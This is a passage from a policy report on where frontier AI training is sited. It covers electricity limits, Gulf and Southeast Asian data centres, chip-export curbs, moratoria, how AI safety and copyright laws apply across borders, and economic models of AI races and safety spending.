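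**Using less at peak times.** Utilities build their grids to meet demand in the few hours a year when it is highest. A data centre that agrees to use less power during those hours may be able to connect before grid upgrades are finished. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Duke University study which found that about 100 gigawatts of flexible demand could connect to American grids in the near term without new power plants or lines.

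Cutting power use during peak hours is probably the cheapest option. By Phillips-Robins and colleagues' figures, a new 100-megawatt data centre earns nearly $200 million a month. If it shut down completely for 1% of the year, it would lose at most $24 million a year, or under $300 million over the 12 years in their model, whereas opening a year late would cost $550 million. A 100-day training run would lose about one day on average, or almost four if all the peak hours fell within it.

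Not every developer does this, for two reasons. According to CSIS's *Power Access for AI*, regulators tend to assume that AI sites can't reduce their demand, so they plan upgrades as if every site drew full power at once. Large customers also get no standard reward for cutting back when power is scarce, although markets already pay power plants to adjust their output.

A developer can also split one training run between sites that already have power. Each site trains a full copy of the model on different text, and the sites combine their adjustments at regular intervals. A model with two trillion weights at 16 bits each produces about four terabytes of adjustments, which take 32 seconds to send over a connection that carries one terabit per second. The developer can pay for faster links, or exchange adjustments less often, which makes training harder to get right.

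Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run across about a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would still need over 800 megawatts on average, as much as the Abilene data centre has now. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they spread training this widely. Linked sites are also harder to protect, because a thief could copy the whole model by getting into any one of them.

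EPRI finds that data centres, especially very large AI training sites, are spreading beyond their traditional hubs to US states with more available power, more land and faster permits. Data centres already use more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity. By 2030 they could use more than a fifth in up to seven other states, including Indiana, Nevada and Wyoming. A developer that moves from Virginia to Indiana stays under the same federal government and doesn't need an export licence for its chips.

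### How much a developer would pay to stay

The run in the worked example would use about 480 megawatts for 100 days, or 1.15 billion kilowatt-hours. At the average American household price of 16 cents, which is more than large industrial customers usually pay, the electricity would cost $184 million. The chips cost almost $10 billion and might last four years, so 100 days of their working life is worth about $675 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a lower share for electricity, from the investment firm New Street Research, which estimates that the yearly loss of value on chips and servers is about seven times the electricity bill.

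A developer should therefore accept very expensive power if the alternative is a long wait. In the Carnegie estimates, paying double for electricity costs less than opening a year late. If a two-year delay costs twice as much as a one-year delay, the developer would do better to pay three times the normal price than to wait two years for power at the normal price.

Moving abroad avoids the wait too, so the developer also has to compare an expensive American site with a foreign one. Suppose on-site gas raises the American site's power bill by half. The extra $221 million is about 2% of the data centre's value, which widens the UAE's lead from 3.5% to about 5.5%. Abu Dhabi would then be modestly more profitable in peacetime. In the short-war scenario, the UAE loses about five percentage points, leaving the two sites almost level.

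These estimates are for 100-megawatt sites, which are now too small for frontier training. A developer might find enough gas turbines for 100 megawatts but be unable to power two gigawatts at any price. If electricity starts to push frontier training abroad, the reason will probably be that no American site is large enough, not that electricity costs too much.

### China and Europe

China has the opposite problem from the United States. According to David Fishman, a specialist in China's electricity sector quoted in Fortune (2025), Chinese planners build power infrastructure before anyone needs it. American developers rely on private investors, who usually want their money back within three to five years, but a power project can take a decade to build and pay off. ruima's *AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently* cites an estimate by the investment bank Macquarie that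 AI's power needs up to 2030 will equal 1–5% of the power China added in the previous five years, and 50–70% of what the United States added.

Figures in earlier sections support the same conclusion. ChinaTalk's count implies about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. If they all used electricity at the same rate as the Huawei chips at Horinger, they would need less than four gigawatts, not counting cooling. China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 alone. Much of that was solar and wind, which on average produce well below their maximum, but it is still far more than the chips would need. Chinese companies do not need to go abroad for electricity, so those that train abroad must be looking for chips.

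European developers can buy the chips but have to wait for power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 34 months from approval to running chips in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany, compared with 24 in the United States and 22 in the UAE. Some developers are reportedly choosing Belgium over Germany because the German grid is congested. Government procedures add to the delay. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its plan for "AI gigafactories", and a year later nobody had started building one. By then Abilene, which received its first chips in June 2025, had been running for most of a year.

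Europe is the clearest example of electricity affecting which country hosts frontier training, but even there it isn't the only cause. Europe has few frontier developers, and a French company can train a large model on computing power rented in Texas while its government improves the grid.

### What the Gulf has running

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced the start of work on a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. The campus was to be the largest such project outside the United States.

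On 8 December 2026, Khazna, the company building the campus, announced that it had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* notes that the site was only then entering commissioning, the tests that come before normal operation. This first part of the campus was therefore not yet doing training or inference for customers. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that Khazna was also about to deliver a 100-megawatt AI data centre in the emirate of Ajman.

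The finished buildings could be used for either purpose. With the same hardware as Abilene, 200 megawatts would support almost 250,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish the worked example's training run in about four months. But New Carlisle has five times as much power, so a developer with access to both would have little reason to train its largest model in Abu Dhabi. The UAE can compete for frontier runs only if the rest of the first gigawatt opens before American sites reach two gigawatts.

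The Gulf's electricity supply is also limited. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. Even if AI projects went first in the queue, the government would still have to build the power plants.

The plans may have changed as well. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, relays a Reuters report that, after Iran threatened the campus, the UAE wants to split it into smaller sites across the country. Reuters relied on six unnamed people and couldn't establish whether anyone had approved the new plan, or how it would affect the cost and schedule. Splitting the campus would make little difference to inference but would make large training runs harder, although distances within the UAE are short compared with the thousands of kilometres in Epoch AI's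 example.

### Attacks and other risks at overseas sites

Brookings reports that Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres on 1 March 2026 damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Iranian state media claimed that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Services from the two centres in the UAE were still disrupted in September, according to Stan. Iran threatened OpenAI's planned site a month after the attacks, in a video with a map that showed the site next to an air base that American forces use.

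These were ordinary cloud data centres, and there's no sign that anyone was training a frontier model in them. A developer that had been doing so could have restarted elsewhere from a saved copy of the model. Losing the chips, and perhaps months while it looked for others, would still have been very expensive.

Builders can make a data centre harder to destroy. According to Stan, the measures under discussion in the UAE include underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, air defences and placing the most sensitive military computing inside mountains. Brookings doubts that such protection would work against large numbers of cheap drones or attacks on the power supply outside the walls.

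Insurance gives some idea of the cost. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteenfold after the fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of cover, or 5%. Their own war scenarios assume yearly premiums of only 0.5% to 1% of the money invested. Prices soon after an attack are probably a poor guide to the long term, but if they stayed near 5%, the UAE would do considerably worse than even the prolonged-war scenario suggests. Epoch AI expected in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz would slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but not stop the worldwide expansion.

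Some of the risks Brookings describes don't require a war. A foreign government could use its own laws to demand data or changes to how a site operates, and close allies have such powers too. It could also threaten to cut off a site during a dispute, once American companies depended on it. Spies might steal a model's weights or tamper with the machines. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns about data centres where several companies rent space, because a spy could get inside as another tenant's employee or supplier. It advises AI companies to find out who the other tenants are before they choose a site in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur for its price.

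A developer can reduce these risks by choosing what it does at each site. An overseas data centre that only runs a finished model still holds the weights, which could be stolen. But the developer can keep its newest model at home until testing is finished, and serve foreign customers with an older one.

### Moratoria on data centres

A moratorium stops new data centre construction for a set period or until a government writes new rules. Residents who support moratoria worry about electricity prices, water, land and how few jobs data centres create. Brookings reports that several American counties already have moratoria and that bills for statewide moratoria are advancing with bipartisan support. Some governors have turned to new taxes on data centres' energy use. The newsletter fasterplease links to a Heatmap report on lawsuits challenging the moratoria as unconstitutional.

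A county moratorium should mostly move a project to another county, since the developer has thousands to choose from. Moving takes time, and in the Carnegie model even a three-month delay costs about $178 million for a 100-megawatt data centre. A statewide moratorium would have a larger effect in states such as Virginia, where companies already have staff, fibre and other data centres. Even then, EPRI's findings suggest that developers of training sites would go to another American state first. If many states passed moratoria at the same time, foreign sites would become much more attractive.

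The bill that Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026 hasn't passed, but it would apply nationwide, so developers couldn't avoid it by moving to another state. Its ban on exporting chips to countries without similar laws would also close off most foreign sites. The effect on training would depend on whether Congress let companies finish the sites they had already started. If it did, they would have several sites of 1.5 gigawatts or more by 2028, enough for the largest runs in the forecast for that year. Otherwise, the biggest American sites would stay at about one gigawatt, and developers would have to link sites, train for longer or settle for smaller models.

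Nobody seems to have measured how much the local moratoria have changed where companies build. Data centres are moving into new states, according to EPRI's data, but power, land, permits and tax breaks could explain this without any moratoria. A better test would compare how applications changed after a moratorium in the counties that adopted one and in similar counties nearby. Researchers could not simply count cancelled projects, because developers often apply in several places for a single data centre, intending to cancel most of the applications.

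## Whether training moves to places with weaker oversight

Rules have moved AI training across borders, most clearly where Chinese developers have trained on rented chips in Southeast Asia because US rules stopped them from buying the same chips. But no frontier developer is publicly known to have moved a training run to avoid a safety law. Developers have little reason to do so, because the main safety laws apply based on who trains a model or where it's sold, wherever the training happens.

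### What would count as a move

Training counts as moving to weaker oversight only if it meets three conditions. It must happen in a different country than it otherwise would have, a rule must be the reason, and the governments that still have authority over the developer, the data centre and the model must together supervise less than before.

An American company that opens a site in the Gulf but still trains its largest model in Indiana doesn't meet the first condition, and one that goes to Norway for cheap hydroelectric power doesn't meet the second. The last condition is the easiest to get wrong, because people tend to compare only the host countries. If a San Francisco company trains in Abu Dhabi and sells the model in Paris, its home government can still give it orders and European law still applies to what it sells, so it has escaped only the rules that applied to the old site.

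Whether a company benefits from moving its training depends a lot on how a government writes the rule. Moving avoids a law that applies only within that government's territory, but not one that covers the company or its product wherever the training happens.

Timing is usually better evidence than companies' stated reasons. In a convincing case, companies would move training soon after a rule took effect, while similar companies not covered by the rule would keep theirs where it was.

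### Chinese developers in Southeast Asia

Southeast Asia fits that pattern. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Chinese companies turned to data centres in the region after the 2022 chip controls. American developers, who could buy the chips at home, kept their largest training runs in the United States.

Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates that 32% of the data-centre capacity operating in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China. Her base case uses known owners and tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63%. In Malaysia and Thailand, more than 45% of capacity is linked to China.

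The gap between the two estimates means nobody outside the industry can say who uses nearly a third of the region's capacity. Most data centres there are colocation sites, where one company owns the building and others rent space in it. Garcia Herrero finds that users built only 16% of capacity in the region for themselves, compared with 48% in the United States. A government that wanted to supervise training in these countries would first have to find out who was training models there.

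These are shares of all data-centre capacity, so they don't show how much training moved. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, may use some of its space to serve videos, for example. Some frontier training did happen abroad, since Moonshot relied on Nvidia chips abroad for Kimi K3. Garcia Herrero expects training capacity to be China's main loss from the November 2026 rule on renting, and notes that two-thirds of Chinese companies' overseas rental demand is in Southeast Asia.

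A pause on new data centres in Singapore also explains part of the boom in Johor, the neighbouring Malaysian state. Singapore stopped approving data centres in 2019 because they used so much land and electricity, and it didn't start again until 2022. Companies that wanted to be near Singapore built in Johor instead. This is good evidence that limiting construction can move data centres to a neighbouring country, but Singapore's limit had nothing to do with what anyone trained.

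### The loans delayed since November 2026

Lenders' reactions give some idea of how much of the region's construction depended on Chinese customers. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 25 November that four loans worth $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters report, adds two more cases. The table lists the borrowers these articles name.

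| Borrower | Loan sought or signed | Known Chinese customer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres, Malaysia | Up to $6.6 billion | ByteDance | Some lenders held off to investigate further |
| Zankore, Indonesia | Up to $3.1 billion | None reported | Banks stopped selling shares of the loan to other lenders |
| PaleBlueDot, South Korean site | About $600 million | Xiaohongshu | Lenders asked whether it needs a US licence |
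| Aolani, Singapore | $480 million | ByteDance | Several banks reassessed the loan |
| Digital Halo, Malaysia | $372 million | Alibaba | One bank decided not to take part |

Nobody had reported a cancelled deal by late November. The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’* (2026) reports that the autumn's fall in AI share prices had already made some lenders nervous. The Star's *Bankers fear US scrutiny of loans involving chips* (2026) reports that, long before the rule, a Western bank had turned down a data-centre deal for fear of a US reaction.

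Still, the banks' questions suggest the rule is the immediate cause. Zankore's lenders want to know whether it can legally ship the chips to Indonesia and rent them out, and what happens if Washington delays, denies or withdraws a licence. Dina (2026), in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*, relays a Bloomberg report that Citigroup and JPMorgan wrote compliance with US chip rules into Bridge's draft loan terms, so a breach could let them declare a default. The two banks made the change before the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive broke, and about a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders said at the time that their firms hadn't changed their terms.

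Despite the delays, AsiaOne cites data showing that Asia-Pacific borrowers raised $36.9 billion for data centres in 2026 up to 2 December, 45% more than in 2025. Estimates of lenders' exposure depend on how it is defined. Garcia Herrero puts loans for projects that earn more than 80% of their revenue from China at $3.6 billion since 2023, out of $48 billion for the region, and says the figure is small because data are scarce. Bridge alone is seeking nearly twice that $3.6 billion. Garcia Herrero's employer, the French bank Natixis, is one of Zankore's lenders, so it has a financial stake in the rule's outcome.

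A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity customers have signed for in Southeast Asia may never be built. His estimate may be too pessimistic. He said operators had contracted for large amounts of electricity in advance, expecting Chinese customers to take half. Because of such contracts, planned capacity can greatly overstate how much training will ever happen there.

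### Whether safety oversight played a part

Southeast Asia meets the first two conditions but doesn't clearly meet the third, because training moved there in response to an American export control. Chinese developers went to Malaysia to get chips, and none of the accounts of the boom mentions a safety law they wanted to escape.

Chinese companies that moved training abroad were also still subject to their home government's main AI rules. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that trained its chatbot in Johor still had to satisfy Beijing's regulators before offering it to Chinese users. Those rules are stricter about political content than about dangerous abilities, but the same rules applied to models trained in China.

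The move may even have increased outside supervision. When a Chinese company trains at home on smuggled or Huawei chips, the US government knows little about what it's doing. In Malaysia, American export law covers the chips, and foreign banks often finance the building. The host government can also act against the operator. Mustaffa reports that after the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities on 24 November, Malaysia's trade ministry had data-centre operators told not to host, rent space to or serve any of them. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) describes a similar instruction a week earlier.

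All of this supervision concerns who uses the chips, not whether customers test their models. But some of the new checks could also support safety rules. A lawyer quoted by AsiaOne expects operators to make customers identify who will use the computing power and report changes in ownership or use. Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies act as checkpoints for safety rules, which would require the same information. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) presents the curbs as a chance for the region to strengthen its regulatory oversight.

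The November rule depends on who the user is, so moving to another country doesn't avoid it. PaleBlueDot's lenders have the same worry about its planned site in South Korea, even though South Korea isn't one of the five countries with new licence requirements. Garcia Herrero says banks and companies are already reviewing deals in Japan, and that the rule may cover ByteDance's data centres in Finland.

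A Chinese developer that can't rent computing power abroad can still train at home on the chips it has. It would have less computing power, and foreign governments would know less about what it was training. Anyone who supports the rule on safety grounds has to weigh the delay to Chinese models against that loss of information.

### Copyright and the place of training

British copyright law shows what can happen when a rule depends on where a model is trained. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the London company Stability AI in early 2023. It argued that Stability had copied millions of its pictures without permission to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

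Getty gave up that claim during the 2025 trial at the High Court in London because there was no evidence that anyone had trained or developed the model in the United Kingdom, according to the judgment quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025). British copyright restricts copying within the country, so copying on servers elsewhere doesn't infringe it, even if the company is British. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* notes that a related claim over Getty's database was also dropped. The judge, Joanna Smith, wrote that Getty had made large parts of the evidence irrelevant by narrowing its case shortly before closing submissions.

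Getty's remaining argument, which could have closed the gap, was that the model was an infringing import. British law treats some imported goods as infringing copies if making them in Britain would have infringed copyright, which stops pirates from avoiding the law by printing books abroad. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) explains that the court rejected the argument because the model's weights never contained or stored copies of the photographs.

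Training abroad may stop protecting developers from British copyright claims. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty got permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* covers the Court of Appeal hearing in November 2026. If Getty wins, a developer could infringe British copyright by importing a model it had lawfully trained in Texas.

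The case doesn't show that Stability went abroad to avoid copyright law. Britain has few large clusters, so a London company that wants a lot of computing power would probably rent it in the United States anyway. But whatever Stability's reasons, a developer choosing between sites in London and Texas now has a legal reason to prefer Texas, at least until the appeal is decided, though it would still face American copyright suits.

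The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach. Article 53 requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect when owners have reserved their rights. If a French newspaper marks its website as off limits for training, a developer that sells in France needs a policy for respecting that restriction, even if it trains in Texas.

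Recital 106, part of the Act's introductory text, applies the copyright duty wherever the copying takes place, so that no developer gains an advantage in Europe by following lower copyright standards elsewhere. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't create duties by themselves. A developer could therefore argue that European copyright law doesn't cover copying in Texas, so there is nothing for its policy to comply with. It is unclear whether the EU could enforce the duty in court in such a case.

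### What the safety laws depend on

The same Act's safety rules also depend on where a model is offered. Article 2 applies them to providers who place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those providers are established. The strictest duties, which include testing a model with adversarial attacks and reporting serious incidents, apply to models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the run in the worked example would use a hundred times that many.

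Training a model in Europe doesn't bring a developer under the Act if it never offers the model there. The developer in the earlier example, moving from Texas to Finland, would face more supervision under the Act only if it also started selling in Europe. If Moonshot finds the European capacity it's looking for, it could train Kimi K4 in the EU without the Act's safety rules applying, as long as it kept the model off the EU market.

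California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly according to who trains the model, and its definitions don't mention where the chips are. It covers anyone who has used, or started to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. None of the largest American sites described earlier is in California, so a law limited to training within the state would have missed almost every frontier run.

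New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. Development in the state is only one of several ways for that version to apply, so a developer that moved its training elsewhere would still be covered if it offered the model to New Yorkers. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

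Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit can cover a developer's testing wherever it trains its models, although auditors may find it harder to inspect a site abroad.

The table applies three of these laws to a large developer based in San Francisco.

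| What the developer does | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains in Texas, sells everywhere | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Trains in Abu Dhabi, sells everywhere | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Trains in Abu Dhabi, sells everywhere except the EU | Doesn't apply | Applies | Applies |
| Trains in Abu Dhabi, uses the model only within the company | Doesn't apply | Applies, with fewer duties | Applies only if part of the development or use is in New York |

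If a law applies to models based on the market where they are released, moving the training from Texas to Abu Dhabi doesn't change whether it applies. The developer's other choices matter more, especially whether it releases the model. A company could use a very capable model only to speed up its own research, and such a law would not cover it. California's law partly covers this case, because large developers must provide the state with summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

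Enforcement is harder when neither the company nor its staff are within the regulator's reach. As worded, SB 53 could cover a Chinese company that trains in Johor and sells only in China, but California has no practical way to fine it. The EU has more leverage over foreign developers that sell in Europe. It requires them to appoint a representative in the Union, can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order a model off the market.

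Open-weight models are the difficult case because a developer can publish the weights once and let other companies sell access. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) finds that at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. Governments can regulate those companies even if they can't regulate DeepSeek. But they can't undo the training, and anyone can download the weights and run them privately.

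American states also face constitutional limits on regulating business outside their borders. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, though nearly all of the pork eaten in California comes from other states. The decision doesn't settle how far SB 53 reaches, because SB 53 regulates developers rather than sales, but it suggests that moving production out of a state won't automatically let a company escape the state's rules.

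### Withholding a model instead of moving it

If a rule applies to products sold in a market, a developer can avoid it only by staying out of that market. Several have done this temporarily in Europe. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had raised concerns. Apple held back its AI features in the EU in 2024 and blamed the bloc's competition rules for large platforms. It released them on European iPhones the following spring.

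Meta went further in July 2024, when it told the news site Axios that it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because the European regulatory environment was unpredictable. When it released Llama 3.2 that September, the licence for the multimodal versions gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. People in Europe could still use products that other companies had built with those models.

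These companies were mainly worried about privacy and competition law, not about having to test for dangerous abilities. The delays therefore show how developers respond to market rules in general, but they aren't evidence that safety laws drive models away. The companies were already training their models outside Europe, so none had to move its training.

If the Carnegie estimates of how revenue affects a data centre's value also work in reverse, withholding a model from a market that brings in 10% of revenue would cut that value by about 17%. A developer would stay out of a large market for long only if the rules there were very expensive to follow.

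The European Commission has also tried to prevent a loophole when developers withhold models from the EU. Under its 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU but another company builds the model into a product for Europeans anyway, that company counts as the model's provider and takes on the provider's duties. It may find them hard to fulfil, since it didn't train the model and may not know what the developer tested.

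Withholding a model from a market protects people there from only some harms. If the model can help a novice grow a pathogen, keeping it out of France does little for the French, because someone elsewhere can still use it and the disease can still spread. Market rules reduce such dangers mainly when a developer decides that making one tested model for everyone is easier than giving up the market.

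### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin mining shows what happens when computing can move. Miners run specialised machines that compete to solve a mathematical puzzle, and the winner receives new bitcoins. In May and June 2021, Chinese authorities shut down mining across the country, citing financial risk and energy use. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated each country's share of the network's computing power from the internet addresses of miners in several large mining pools.

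| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

The August figures overstate how quickly mining moved. If China's 46% had disappeared and nobody had added machines elsewhere, the American share would still have risen from 17% to 31% and Kazakhstan's from 8% to 15%. Most of the change by August therefore came from mining that had stopped rather than relocated. By January 2022 the network had recovered to about its size before the ban, so the American share of 38% that month reflected real growth.

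China's recorded share of zero was also misleading. Some miners there had probably kept working in secret, connecting through other countries to hide their location. Once they became less cautious, its recorded share rose to about a fifth of the network.

Mining meets the first two conditions, because a ban moved it abroad within months. It moved to weaker oversight in the sense that any country that allows mining supervises it less strictly than one that bans it. But the United States, which gained the most mining, has courts, tax authorities and environmental rules. Kazakhstan attracted miners with cheap coal power, then cut off their electricity in early 2022 when its grid ran short of power. Miners seem to have cared more about cheap electricity and available space than about weak regulators.

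Frontier training is much harder to move than cryptocurrency mining. A typical mining machine of 2021 drew about 3.3 kilowatts and worked independently, so its owner could put a few hundred in shipping containers wherever there was power and an ordinary internet connection. The chips in a frontier training run depend on one another, and most now need liquid cooling, so a developer can't split 290,000 of them among whatever buildings are available.

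Bitcoin miners could also send their machines to Kazakhstan without US approval, whereas moving frontier chips to many countries requires an export licence, and since November 2026 a change of user can require one too. A bitcoin sells for the same price wherever it was mined, and the buyer doesn't need to know who mined it, but a frontier developer has to sell its model to identifiable customers in markets whose governments can set conditions.

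The comparison with mining will get closer for models behind the frontier. In a little over six years, by the earlier calculation from Scher and colleagues' figures, about 290 H100s will be enough to train a model like today's best. They would draw roughly half a megawatt, as much as 150 of the mining machines, and their owner could hide them in a warehouse. Regulators enforcing a safety law can count on a frontier run being hard to move or hide, but if the law also has to cover models only as capable as past frontier models, they will face the same problem China had with its miners.

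## What models of AI races predict about safety spending

Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of AI races to work out when competition makes developers skimp on safety. In most of these models, spending on safety slows a developer down, and a disaster hurts everyone, whoever causes it. Denying compute to a rival can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on the assumptions. The modellers mostly chose their numbers for illustration, so the results show what would follow if the assumptions were true.

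### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much of the later work extends. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

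A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" towards the winner if another team succeeds. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9, team B has 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A chose a safety level of 0.8, its score would be 0.9 − 0.8, or 0.1. B could beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.5, for an expected payoff of almost 0.5. It would expect only 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, from letting A win, so it would undercut A. A therefore has to lower its safety to 0.6, where B expects 0.3 whether it undercuts A or lets A win. A then wins the race, with a 40% chance of disaster.

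In general, the leader's safety equals the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1:

| Gap between A and B | Enmity | A's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |

If chip controls widened the gap from 0.3 to 0.4 and changed nothing else, the chance of disaster would fall from 40% to 20%. If they also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the chance of disaster would instead rise to 50%. In this model, controls on a rival therefore help only if they widen the gap by a larger proportion than they raise enmity.

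How careful the leader is depends on its lead over the runner-up. If two American companies are in front, holding back a Chinese company in third place doesn't affect how careful the leader is.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average chance of disaster when each team's capability is random. The table applies their formulas to capabilities between 0 and 1.

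| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them increase the danger. So does information about the teams' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has more reason to skimp on safety.

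The risks fall if skill matters more than corner-cutting. When capability ranges from 0 to 4, two teams with an enmity of 1 have a 0% chance of disaster if they know neither team's capability, 8% if each knows only its own, and 23% if they know both. Full information is now the worst case because the leader takes big risks whenever the other team is close. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, but it then wins only if its rival is weak too, which happens less often than the two teams being close.

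### How much a small lead is worth

In the original model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, and uses a number called decisiveness to measure how reliably the better performer wins. In a two-country race, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, 65% if it is 6, and 88% if it is 20.

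More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners brings a bigger advantage. Decisiveness also affects whether countries should reveal their capabilities. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below about 6, because countries with very different capabilities learn that they are far apart and compete less. Above that level, secrecy is safer because openness would also reveal which races are close.

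Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted of a large arsenal without proving that it existed, and the United States, believing it was behind, built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had four. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik shows the opposite danger, because it publicly proved that the two countries were close and started the space race. These cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, so they don't test it.

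Nobody knows how decisive an AI race would be. RAND contrasts the view that rivals would gradually erode an early lead in human-level AI with the view that the leader could keep it permanently. The answer affects whether racing is worth the risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a country that accepts a lower level of safety, 0.85 instead of 1, to gain speed on a rival that pauses. By its formulas, racing would raise the country's chance of winning from 50% to 82% if technological uncertainty were 0.1, but only to 54% if it were 1. A country that expected the smaller gain would have much less reason to accept the lower level of safety.

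Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster. The more the loser's precautions matter, the less each country spends on safety, because each gets less of the benefit of its own caution. This makes the race more dangerous. It also weakens the case for denying rivals chips, since a developer with few chips may never take the lead but could still release a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

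### When expensive compute makes developers safer

Most race models treat capability as given. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), developers instead buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and its safety determines how likely it is to avoid causing a disaster. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, even if it loses the race.

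Three numbers determine what happens when the price of compute changes:

- α is the percentage by which the odds of avoiding disaster improve when a developer uses 1% more compute for safety.
- β is the percentage by which performance improves when it uses 1% more compute for performance.
- θ is the percentage by which those odds worsen when performance rises by 1%. A high θ means a large safety tax, which is the performance, money or time a developer gives up to make a model safer.

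For identical developers, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β, meaning that performance grows faster with spending than safety can keep up.

For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, or odds of 9 to 1. It then doubles the compute it uses for both safety and performance. The extra safety work multiplies the odds by 1.41. If θ is 1.5, the extra performance divides them by 1.68, so the probability of avoiding disaster falls to about 88%. If θ is 0.5, the extra performance divides them by 1.19, and the probability rises to about 91%. Making compute more expensive would reduce risk in the first case and increase it in the second.

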